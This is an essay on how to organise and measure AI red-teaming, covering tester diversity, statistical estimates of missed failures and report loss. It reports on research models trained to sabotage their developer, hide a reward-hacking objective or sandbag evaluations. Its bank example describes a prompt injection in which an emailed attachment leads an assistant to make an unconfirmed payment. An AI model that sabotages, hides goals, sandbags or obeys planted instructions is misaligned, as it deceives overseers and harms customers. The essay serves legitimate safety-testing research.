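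The paper illustrates the result with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight faults in each of two simulated programs, either by reading the code or by running it. The researchers had planted the faults, which they chose from real ones they had seen at signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 readers and 36 runners remained. Some faults were far easier for one group than for the other. For example, 15% of the readers and 94% of the runners missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and only 28% of the runners missed another.

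Littlewood and colleagues used the individual results to calculate what pairs would miss:

| Pair | Faults missed in program 1 | Faults missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two runners | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if the covariance were zero | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although readers were better than runners when working alone. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, so a mixed pair can do best without a negative covariance. A negative covariance also doesn't guarantee that a mixed pair will do best, because one method may be much weaker than the other.

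A more dependable rule is that a mixed pair of testers never does worse than the average of the two matched pairs. If two types of tester miss a given fault with probabilities a and b, a mixed pair misses it with probability ab, and the matched pairs miss it with probabilities a² and b². Because (a − b)² can't be negative, ab can't be larger than the average of a² and b². Littlewood and colleagues prove that if the two matched pairs would do equally well, a mixed pair does better than either, unless both types are equally likely to miss each fault. So an organiser with no reason to prefer two engineers to two advisers should choose one of each.

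The best pair can change if some failures matter more than others. If the leak counts three times as much as the bad advice, two engineers score 2.71 and the mixed pair scores 2.50. The formulas also assume that testers work independently. If the adviser starts by copying the engineer's prompts, the two testers are likely to miss more of the same failures.

### Provoking a failure and recognising it

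A tester has to make the system fail and then notice the failure. The probability p_ij combines these two steps, and a tester's background can affect either one.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) has examples of testers' backgrounds affecting both what they ask a model for and what they recognise as harmful. Participants at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab tested image generators. One prompt from Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a West African ethnic group, but the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Anyone could see that this was wrong, but few people outside the region would have thought to ask for it. In Nigeria, some participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because of a local association between cats and witchcraft. Many other testers could have produced that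 picture without seeing a problem.

Suppose two testers each provoke a certain failure half the time, but one recognises it 90% of the time when it occurs and the other only 20%. Their chances of finding it are 45% and 10%. If the organiser keeps the transcripts, a more knowledgeable rater can later find the failures the second tester missed, but not failures that no tester provoked. So a developer needs different testers if the current ones don't provoke the failure, and different raters if the failure occurs but goes unrecognised.

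### Members of the groups under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) measured the two steps separately. In this Google DeepMind study, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a language model, trying to make it break an assigned rule. For attacks involving hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by gender, race or both. The researchers assigned about half of these attacks to members of the target group and the rest to other people.

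| Measure | Members of the target group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Testers: attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Testers: attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Raters: hate speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 40% to 41% |
| Raters: stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% |

Neither difference between the testers was statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. Among the raters, the difference was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Shared identity had a clearer effect on what people judged harmful than on how often their attacks succeeded.

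But success rates measure only how able each group was, not whether the groups found different failures. The engineer and the adviser in the bank example have similar averages but still make a good pair. To detect this difference, Weidinger and colleagues would have had to compare the failures each group found.

The raters differed in what they objected to as well as in how strict they were. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's prejudiced remark pass. A panel of only one kind of rater could miss some of what the other would flag. Sharing an identity or a profession also didn't make people agree. The researchers had matched most of the study's raters to the task by identity or profession, and agreement among all the raters was 0.50, where 1 would be perfect.

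In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, the 20 testers were students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from universities in Seoul. They drew on their own lives to write prompts. One worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain district usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he had the model play such a parent. Another said that someone who hadn't experienced the stereotype couldn't ask deeper questions.

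That may be true, but the study can't show it, because it had no outsiders for comparison. The participants also judged their own attacks. Many counted a reply as harmful if it treated discrimination as a fact of life that graduates had to overcome for themselves. An outsider might have provoked the same reply and called it realistic, so the participants' success rate can't show whether their experience helped them provoke harmful replies or recognize them.

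Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and they came away believing that others valued their group less. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. In Rastogi and colleagues' project, about 39% of the students in Punjab used the counselling that the organisers had paid for. Organisers who recruit people because a model's failures would hurt them are also exposing those people to the failures.

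### Language and local knowledge

*Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which 54 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural bias in language models. The organisers included Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Participants wrote as ordinary users would, first in English and then in a regional language, and flagged replies they considered biased. Trained annotators then accepted or rejected each flag.

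One tester from Singapore asked a model for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. These choices matched local stereotypes about each group's vices, but most readers elsewhere would see an ordinary story.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) found that annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged replies in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. The report takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills and other factors may have contributed. The percentages are shares of what participants flagged, so they measure how often annotators agreed with participants rather than how often the models failed. Part of the gap could also come from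 who did the judging, since staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English replies and an annotator for each country scored the others.

A second challenge avoided this problem. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) had over 80 participants from 14 countries try to extract protected data from simulated apps, so success didn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the organisers' first observations, one participant needed more than an hour to extract the data from an app in English but got it at once in Khmer. This is a single example, and the participant may have learned something from the first attempt, but it suggests how a Khmer speaker could find a failure that an equally skilled English speaker would miss.

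*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compared matched prompts in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, with one version translated directly from English and the other adapted to local circumstances. The adapted versions produced more failures in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Both versions were in the same language, so the difference most plausibly comes from the local knowledge in the adapted prompts. The study did not compare testers, but someone has to supply that knowledge when writing the prompts.

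Rastogi and colleagues compared their testers' work with Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge that used the same interface and drew over half its participants from North America. Their project collected 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images, while Adversarial Nibbler collected 3,025. Only 83 prompts appeared in both.

This small overlap is weak evidence of regional differences, because people rarely type exactly the same sentence, even if they come from the same town. A comparison of two teams from the same university would show how much overlap to expect. The themes are better evidence. Violence, nudity and professions came up in every region, while other groups of prompts came almost entirely from one region or country. The Indian participants targeted religion more than the others did, and the Nigerian submissions included more racial and ethnic hatred. Some failures didn't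 fit the standard categories of harm, such as pictures of people keeping peacocks as pets, which is illegal under Indian wildlife law.

The organisers had also encouraged local material through workshops on using local metaphors and symbols, and they gave weekly feedback through university staff. The differences therefore reflect both who the testers were and what the organisers asked them to do. Cultural references appeared in 58% of the local participants' prompts, compared with 74% of those from the online challenge, but the local participants covered a wider range of topics, including food, rituals and places.

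### Crowds, experts and automated attackers

A red team's work can be less varied than its membership. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of the roughly 300 crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise made some 80% of the attacks. If those 50 think alike, the other 250 add little variety. Some workers were also much more effective than others, and some produced large numbers of attacks by changing a few words in a template.

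Only 115 of the workers completed a demographic survey, and 82% of those described themselves as white. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link workers' backgrounds to their attacks. The exercise shows that the results depend a great deal on the individual testers, but it doesn't show whether their demographic characteristics matter.

Adversarial Nibbler had a similar imbalance. Much of its data looked unlike anything from Ghana, Nigeria or India, and most of that unusual data came from one participant. Someone who compared only the totals might have mistaken one person's habits for a cultural difference.

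After the 2024 challenge in Singapore, 308 people took part in an online version. Annotators accepted 60.8% of the replies these participants flagged, almost the same as the 60.4% for the 54 invited experts, who came from fields such as linguistics and sociology. The experts averaged about 25 accepted findings each in half a day, compared with six for the online participants over 12 days. But the online participants could do as little as they liked, and they came from a slightly different set of countries. IMDA didn't design the exercise to compare the two groups, and the totals don't show whether they found the same biases.

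Even a large and varied group of attackers may miss problems that ordinary users run into. Weidinger and colleagues sampled red-team conversations from their own exercise, Anthropic's and a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON. They sorted these by topic together with conversations that users of a Google model had flagged. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with under 1% of the red teamers'. Some users may have flagged replies that were unhelpful but harmless, and the grouping may partly reflect writing style. But a gap this large suggests that people told to attack a model have something in common even when they are demographically varied.

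Instructions can change what a team looks at even if its members stay the same. A quarter of the conversations sampled from Weidinger and colleagues' exercise were in a group mainly about gender bias, compared with 4% of Anthropic's. Weidinger and colleagues had told their testers to target gender and race, whereas Anthropic had left the choice of topic fairly open.

An automated attacker with a 1% chance of finding a failure on each independent run is almost certain to find it within 1,000 runs, so adding a person who is much better at finding that failure makes almost no difference. But if the attacker has no chance, perhaps because the software that scores its results doesn't detect the harm, more runs won't help. Rastogi and colleagues found that the ratings of existing image safety classifiers often differed from their participants' judgements of what was harmful, so an attacker that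 relied on those classifiers would discard some of the failures the participants reported.

The most valuable human testers are those who find failures that an automated attacker would miss. Testing this would require comparing individual findings, because people could find every failure the machine missed and still have a lower total success rate. Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare the variety of human and automated attacks in future work. The South Korean study cites earlier research in which human red teams were better at uncovering stereotypes that depend on context, and another case in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

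### When are demographic differences useful?

Demographic diversity is good evidence of functional diversity when the trait brings knowledge the test needs. Someone who grew up speaking Khmer can test a model in Khmer, and someone from Singapore is more likely to notice what is wrong with the prisoners' names. For these tests, an organiser can reasonably recruit by language or country.

The evidence that testers' backgrounds matter is weaker when most of the likely testers already know the stereotype. Matching may have made so little difference to attacks in Weidinger and colleagues' exercise because all the participants lived in the United States, where many people know the common stereotypes about one another's race and gender. The raters' results suggest that personal experience still affects how people judge the replies, so there is good reason to have varied raters even if the testers'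 backgrounds matter less.

For many other failures, there is no particular reason to expect testers' demographic characteristics to help find them. A security engineer may have had the same training as a colleague from another country and specialise in a different kind of system from one who grew up in the same town. The participants in Ghana, Nigeria and India came from very different places, but the organisers recruited them all from universities, so they may know little about how the same models fail older people or those who can't read.

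A demographic survey can also miss the difference that matters for a particular test. Two South Koreans of the same age, gender and ethnicity would look identical on most of these surveys, even if one had studied in Seoul and the other at a regional university. An organiser testing how a model talks about regional graduates would need to ask first where each tester had studied.

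## How can a red team measure what it has missed or left out?

A red team's report does not show how many failures the team missed or how many it found but left out. A developer has to estimate the missed failures from the pattern of the ones that testers found. The failures left out of the report are easier to measure, because anyone can count them if there is a record of what each tester knew before the team wrote it.

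### The overlap between two teams

Suppose two teams test the same model without any contact. The first finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's failures. If it found half of all the others too, its 15 are half the total, which must be

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them the teams know of 25, so about five remain undiscovered and their joint coverage is about 83%.

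Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate animal populations by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection. Inspectors use it to decide when to stop. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that when many defects are each found by only one inspector, this suggests that many remain undetected, while defects found by several inspectors suggest that few do.

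The formula assumes that a failure the first team found is no easier for the second team than any other failure. To see what happens otherwise, take the security engineer and the debt adviser from the previous section, and suppose a system has 100 failures, half of them like the leak and half like the bad advice. On average, the results would be:

| Pair | First tester finds | Second tester finds | Both find | At least one finds | Estimated total |
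|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 35 | 35 | 18.5 | 51.5 | 66 |
| An engineer and an adviser | 35 | 30 | 8 | 57 | 131 |

The estimate of total failures is too low for the two engineers, who overlap a lot because both try the attacks that are obvious to an engineer, and too high for the engineer and the adviser, who partly cover different areas. A developer who relied on these estimates would conclude that the engineers had found 78% of the failures and the mixed pair only 43%, although the mixed pair found more. If two testers covered completely different areas, they would have no findings in common and the formula would give no answer.

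Real red teams could overlap too much or too little. Weidinger and colleagues found that testers in the DEF CON and Anthropic exercises concentrated on malicious uses and on narrow failures such as leaks of personal information. Two teams like these would probably overlap too much. A team instructed to target gender and race, as Weidinger and colleagues' own team was, would overlap with them too little.

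*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more flexible versions of the method that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how good testers are. These versions should help when certain failures are hard for everyone to find, but they are less suited to a team in which each tester is good at finding a different kind of failure.

Capture-recapture also can't separate failures that nobody found from failures that testers found but didn't report. Suppose each of the two teams in the first example omits a random fifth of its findings from its report. The reports will list 16 and 12 failures, with about 6.4 in common, and the estimate will still be 30. But the two reports will cover only about 22 different failures, so the developer will think about eight are undiscovered when testers have already found about three of those.

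### Failures seen only once

The number of failures a red team has missed may matter less than how often people will run into them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

The usual way to estimate the chance that the next observation will show a new failure mode is a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It divides the number of failure modes seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose a developer checks 500 conversations drawn at random from ordinary use, each with at most one failure, and sees 12 failure modes, five of them only once. The chance that the next conversation will show a new failure mode is about 5 in 500, or 1%. This is because a conversation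 picked at random from the 500 would show a failure mode absent from the other 499 only if it was one of the five conversations whose failure mode appeared once.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest and uses the rare species in the sample to estimate how many species are still missing. Böhme's shorter paper, *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

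The same paper estimates the total number of species by adding f₁² / (2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If two of the developer's 12 failure modes appeared twice, the estimated total is 12 + 25/4, or about 18. That 1% chance would then be the combined chance of the six undiscovered modes.

Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate. But the margin of error is wide for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee under which an estimate from 500 observations will be within about 23 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Narrowing this to one point would take more than 250,000 observations. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the error will often be much smaller, but a developer can't assume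 that it is.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same fraction to defects that users meet while trying out a product before release. They call the result an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. The estimate is too high on average, because it treats every defect seen once as a sign of others still unseen, but it can be too low in any one sample. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, yet the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. A developer who wants a reliable upper bound has to add a margin for sampling error, as they suggest.

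Li, Hays and colleagues build in such a margin in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026). Their bound stays valid even if the developer recalculates it after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough, which would undermine an ordinary confidence limit. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of an unseen failure in the next session was below 10%. Letting an AI judge do most of the labelling cut the number of carefully checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

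### Assumptions that red teaming breaks

These methods work best on a random sample of ordinary use, but red teamers choose strange prompts on purpose, so the rate at which they find new failures doesn't indicate how often users will. The method from Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for an unusual mix of tests, but only if the developer knows how much more likely each test was than it would be in real use, and nobody knows that for a prompt a tester has just invented.

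Testers also build on what has worked. If someone submits 50 versions of one successful template, that failure looks common, and failures seen only once make up a smaller share of all attempts, which lowers the estimate. Böhme's fuzzer similarly built on earlier successes, and he found that the resulting error shrank as the number of inputs grew, but human testers make far fewer attempts than a fuzzer.

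The opposite problem can occur if the team deletes duplicates from its records. When the developer applies the formula to the finished list, every failure appears exactly once and the estimate is 100%. Fixing failures during the campaign also causes trouble, because the findings then come from several different systems.

Failures may also come in clusters. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, imagines that all the animals live in one cave, so an explorer finds either none of them or all of them. An explorer who samples only outside the cave cannot predict what is in it. A universal jailbreak is a bit like the cave, since one discovery exposes many failures at once.

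Even a perfect random sample has limits. Böhme notes that such guarantees cover only the failures that testers can recognise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds that harmful replies can be too rare to appear in testing but still occur once a model has many users. If a prompt draws a dangerous reply once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who tries it 100 times will almost certainly see none, while a million users who each send it once will get about ten. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure would do.

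### Comparing private logs with the report

A red team can measure reporting loss without assuming anything about undiscovered failures. As in the software inspection studies, each tester lists their findings before the team confers. Someone outside the team keeps the lists sealed until the report is final, then merges them, removes duplicates and checks which findings appear in the report.

The organiser should count findings that first came up at the meeting separately from those on the original lists. Suppose the bank team's four lists contain 18 different findings, and its report contains 14, one of which first came up at the meeting. Only 13 of the original findings made it into the report, so the reporting loss is 5 out of 18, or 28%. Counting the new finding as one of the originals would understate the loss as 4 out of 18, or 22%.

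Recording how many testers made each finding can also help explain the losses. If 11 of the 18 findings had a single finder and all five losses were among them, the team lost 45% of those findings and none of the rest. This would suggest the same bias seen in inspection meetings. If the losses were spread evenly across all 18, a narrow assignment or a strict editor would be a more likely cause.

Someone has to rerun the omitted attacks to check that they work, because dropping a mistaken entry doesn't lose a finding. The sealed lists may also be incomplete, since a tester who is afraid to report something may leave it off the private list too, and nobody can list a failure they didn't notice. Writing a list may itself make people more likely to speak up, in which case the measured loss will understate the loss in teams that don't keep lists. Automatic transcripts avoid this last problem,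 but someone has to read them.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much a report can leave out even when the transcripts are complete. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, with a summary of each and an overall report on each model. The individual summaries almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports mentioned it for only one of the three saboteurs.

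A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. Treutlein and colleagues think the evidence got lost among many examples of milder misbehaviour, which even the two models without sabotage training showed more often than Anthropic's released models do. The problem might therefore be smaller in an ordinary audit. But the findings left out of the report were complete, and some included explicit statements of a wish to sabotage the company.

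### Anthropic's auditing game

Comparing logs with a report works for complete findings. To count lost partial clues, researchers have to know the answer in advance.

Anthropic provided a precedent in 2025 with an auditing game. Researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

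Because the researchers knew the answer, they could tell a correct finding from a plausible guess, which is rarely possible with a real model. But they scored whole teams, which doesn't show what each member knew. Perhaps nobody on the unsuccessful team came across the decisive evidence, or perhaps one person did and the others talked them out of it. With only four teams, the result is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

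More games would help, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is close to impossible. For these reasons, Anthropic reran the game with AI agents.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute asked one team of three or four people to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. In the first phase, the team classified one model correctly and wrongly labelled all three models that were not sandbagging as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it classified two models correctly. An experiment that plants a failure in every system would miss false positives like those in the first phase.

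### An experiment on pooling

Researchers could combine a game like Anthropic's with a hidden profile to find out whether AI red teams leave out what their members know. They would build several versions of an assistant like the bank's, leave some clean, and plant two kinds of failure in the rest. Some would be complete failures, like Asha's leaked balance, and others would be chains of four ordinary-looking behaviours, like the attack by email. Each of a team's four testers would work on a different part of the system, so only one of them could see each link in a chain. All four would see the same reassuring test results.

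A pilot study would have to confirm that most people recognise a chain when they see all four links and that few do when they see only one. The first check matters because a team can have all the evidence and still misinterpret it. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Their auditing agents read summaries that described this behaviour, but mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. Without a pilot, researchers might attribute a failure of reasoning to poor pooling.

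After testing, everyone would submit a sealed list of failures. The researchers wouldn't ask for the links as well, since the question might draw attention to them. Software would record which links each tester had seen, and a questionnaire after the final report would ask which ones they had noticed. The researchers would assign teams at random to one of the first three arrangements below and recruit other people for the fourth:

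| Arrangement | What happens in the next hour |
|---|---|
| Free discussion | The team talks however it likes, then writes a report |
| Procedure | Each member describes how their part of the system normally behaves before anyone gives a view on release, then the team writes a report |
| Nominal group | Members keep testing alone, and the researchers merge their lists |
| Full information | One person reads all four testers' logs and writes a report |

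The nominal groups get the extra hour of testing so that they have as much working time as the teams that meet. Merging the nominal groups' lists keeps every complete finding, so if the discussion groups lose any, the cause is meeting or writing a joint report. The nominal groups should rarely identify a chain, because none of their members sees more than one link.

If teams using the procedure identify more chains than teams using free discussion, then ordinary teams are failing to pool what they know. If neither kind of team does well but people with full information do well, the procedure isn't bringing out enough of what team members know. If teams report nearly everything on their sealed lists but still miss many of the complete failures, they need different testers more than better meetings.

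The experiment would be expensive. If free discussion identified 20% of the chains and the procedure 50%, and each team had one chain to find, the researchers would need about 40 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 320 testers, and the other two arrangements would require more. Giving each team several systems to test would reduce the number. Using AI agents would be cheaper still, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each model with each set of tools. But agents don't have a boss to please or a reputation to protect. Human testers who know that researchers have planted something may search harder and share more than usual, so the experiment would probably understate how much an ordinary red team leaves out.

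## How should a model evaluation be organised?

Nobody appears to have tested a complete red-teaming procedure against an alternative. The evidence supports separate steps, some much better than others:

| Step | Main evidence | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose testers who find different failures, above a minimum standard | Probability model, data on pairs of software testers | Good for the principle, untested on red teams | A trial for each applicant |
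| Test alone and keep private logs | Experiments on software inspection and brainstorming | Strong | Some duplicated work |
| Merge the logs before anyone confers | Inspection experiments, tests of AI agents | Fairly strong | An evening's work for someone who isn't testing |
| Start the discussion with findings that only one person has | Studies of which faults meetings lose | Strong for the problem, untested as a remedy | Time spent on trivial findings |
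| Look for clues that combine | Hidden-profile experiments, tests of AI agents | Moderate for sharing facts, weak for ways of joining them | Hours that may produce nothing |
| List failures before rating them or discussing release | Experiments on early preferences | Strong for the problem, mixed for the remedy | Managers wait longer for a verdict |
| Keep minority findings in the report | Inspection losses, disagreement among raters | Indirect | More false positives |
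| Give findings a route around management | Interviews | Anecdotal | An independent person with authority |

Suppose the bank has one week to test its payment assistant before release. Ines, who works for the bank but not on the team that built the assistant, can hire six testers.

### Choosing the six

Ines has an old version of the assistant with 12 known failures. She asks each applicant to test it for half a day and turns down anyone who finds fewer than three. Asha, Bram, Carla, Dov and Farid find nine of the 12 between them, and she hires all five. One applicant for the last place finds six failures, but the five had already found all of them. Ines gives the place to Esi, a debt adviser who finds only four, because two of those are new.

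She needs a minimum standard because, in the coverage model, a weak specialist can add less than a second good tester of the same kind. But the standard should be low, since a high one would bring back selection by individual score, which can fill a large team with people who find the same things. Half a day is also a small sample, so a difference of one failure between two applicants means little.

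The trial also favours applicants who test the way earlier testers did, because those testers found the 12 known failures. Ines partly corrects for this bias by keeping a place for someone from a field that no earlier tester came from. She gives it to Farid, a fraud investigator.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also argue for mixing AI specialists with people from cybersecurity, because attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities first. Critics think AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity habits would hold red teaming back. The case for mixing is strong for the bank,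 since its assistant also opens attachments, stores notes and moves money.

### What the instructions rule out

Before testing starts, Ines has to write the testers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on how much the wording matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Anthropic's and Meta's, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific asked for instructions for making the poison ricin.

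An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Another model scored the replies, and 20,812 of them were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific target | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

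The averages hide differences between kinds of harm. Specific instructions did best for psychological harm, at 22.7%, but worst for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, 13.9% of the broad physical-harm attacks succeeded but only 5.3% of the specific ones did, apparently because naming something like ricin triggered refusals.

Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so the evidence on those is experimental. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because the five original texts already differed in whether they included them, and something else about those texts could explain the results. The four features in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in success. The pattern held when a stronger model carried out the attacks, but no human testers took part.

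The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Switching between kinds of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching between target models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that few reported failures in an area are evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that organisers should disclose the instructions along with the results.

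If the instructions keep every tester away from a certain kind of attack, the team can't find the failures that attack would expose, however many testers it has and however well they pool information. Ines therefore gives each tester an area, one worked example that no other tester gets, and a request to note anything odd outside that area. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different failures they exposed, and six people imitating the same example could succeed often while exposing only a few different failures.

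### Monday to Wednesday: testing alone

The six testers work separately and don't discuss what they see, unless a failure is already hurting real customers. Software saves every conversation. Each tester also keeps a log with three headings: failures, suspicions and routine behaviour.

The last heading is for partial clues, such as the assistant's habit of copying attachments into its notes, which Bram would never list as a failure. Recording everything the assistant does would take too long, so Ines asks each tester for eight lines on the inputs and outputs of their part of the system.

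On Wednesday the testers swap areas without seeing one another's logs. This takes a day they could have spent searching their own areas more deeply, but it means more failures are found by a second tester. Software inspectors also found more defects when they searched alone a second time than when they held a meeting.

### Thursday: from six logs to one list

On Wednesday evening Ines merges the logs. After removing duplicates she has 22 failures, 13 of them found by only one team member, six suspicions and 48 lines of routine behaviour. She keeps the original entries underneath the merged ones, because two entries that look alike may describe different failures. She uses software to flag possible duplicates but not to replace the logs with a summary, because the automated reports in Anthropic's sabotage experiment left out two of the three saboteurs.

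The testers read the merged log before they talk. They then spend five minutes on each of the 13 failures that only one tester found, which takes just over an hour, and skip the nine that several testers have already seen. The tester who found each failure runs the attack in front of the others.

Farid's attack once made the assistant pay the same invoice twice, but a colleague who tries it two more times sees nothing wrong. If the attack works once in 20 attempts on average, two attempts will miss the problem 90% of the time. It would take 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it, so Ines sets a script to run them overnight. Ahmad and colleagues mention a simpler aid, an interface that displays several replies from the model side by side.

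Bram suspects that the assistant pushes loans on people in debt. Discussion can't settle this, so Esi spends the afternoon testing the assistant in 40 conversations.

Next the team looks for clues that combine. The 48 lines of routine behaviour contain 194,580 possible sets of four, far too many to read through. But because each line records an input and an output, the testers can start from something harmful, such as a payment the customer never confirmed, and work backwards:

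| Tester | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Dov | An instruction from the customer to skip confirmation | A payment without confirmation |
| Carla | A passage in the assistant's notes | Something the assistant treats as the customer's instruction |
| Bram | An open attachment | A passage in the assistant's notes |
| Asha | An email from a stranger | An open attachment |

The last step in the chain is something a stranger controls. Dov emails the assistant a document with an invoice and an instruction to pay it without asking, and the assistant pays. More generally, Sinha and colleagues point out that a system can be vulnerable even when each component is secure.

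With this method, the team could miss the link if Bram wrote "memory" where Carla wrote "notes", and it can't complete a chain if nobody logged one of the steps. A language model could suggest more chains, but somebody would have to test each one.

By the end of Thursday the list has 23 failures. The testers wait until then to rate severity, which they do privately and on a scale they agreed beforehand, and they discuss release only after rating. Keeping to this order adds almost no work, but it is easy to disrupt. If a manager asks on Tuesday whether the assistant looks ready, any tester who answers has taken a position on release before the list is complete.

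### Friday: the report and its readers

A failure comes off the list only if somebody shows that the entry is mistaken, even if most of the team votes to remove it. The report marks each entry as repeated, not yet repeated or disputed. Farid's double payment happened three times in the 59 overnight runs, so it counts as repeated.

Esi found that the assistant recommended loans to six of her 40 customers who couldn't repay them. She rates this 5 out of 5 for severity, and the other testers all rate it 2. The average of 2.5 would put the finding well down the list, so the report puts it on the first page, with all the ratings and Esi's reasons.

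Keeping disputed findings means more false positives, and each one takes up someone's time. A first page with 20 alarming entries may also get less attention than one with five. Ines therefore lets each tester put at most two disputed findings on the first page. The rest stay in the body of the report, where the bank's staff can check the repeated failures first.

Ines also needs a way to report bad news even if the product manager doesn't want it reported. Before the week begins, the two of them sign rules of engagement, a practice that Sinha and colleagues recommend borrowing from cybersecurity. The rules cover what the testers may attack and who may halt a test, and they require the report to record any halt and why it happened. On Friday the report goes to the product manager and the board's risk committee at the same time. The manager can add comments but can't edit the findings.

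The interviews with red teamers are evidence that managers sometimes resist findings, but not that sending the findings to a second recipient solves the problem. A committee that receives every minor failure may stop reading the reports. Sending findings to a second recipient may also make the product manager less willing to cooperate with the next test.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors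 to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If testers can reach the committees and auditors directly, they could report findings without going through management.

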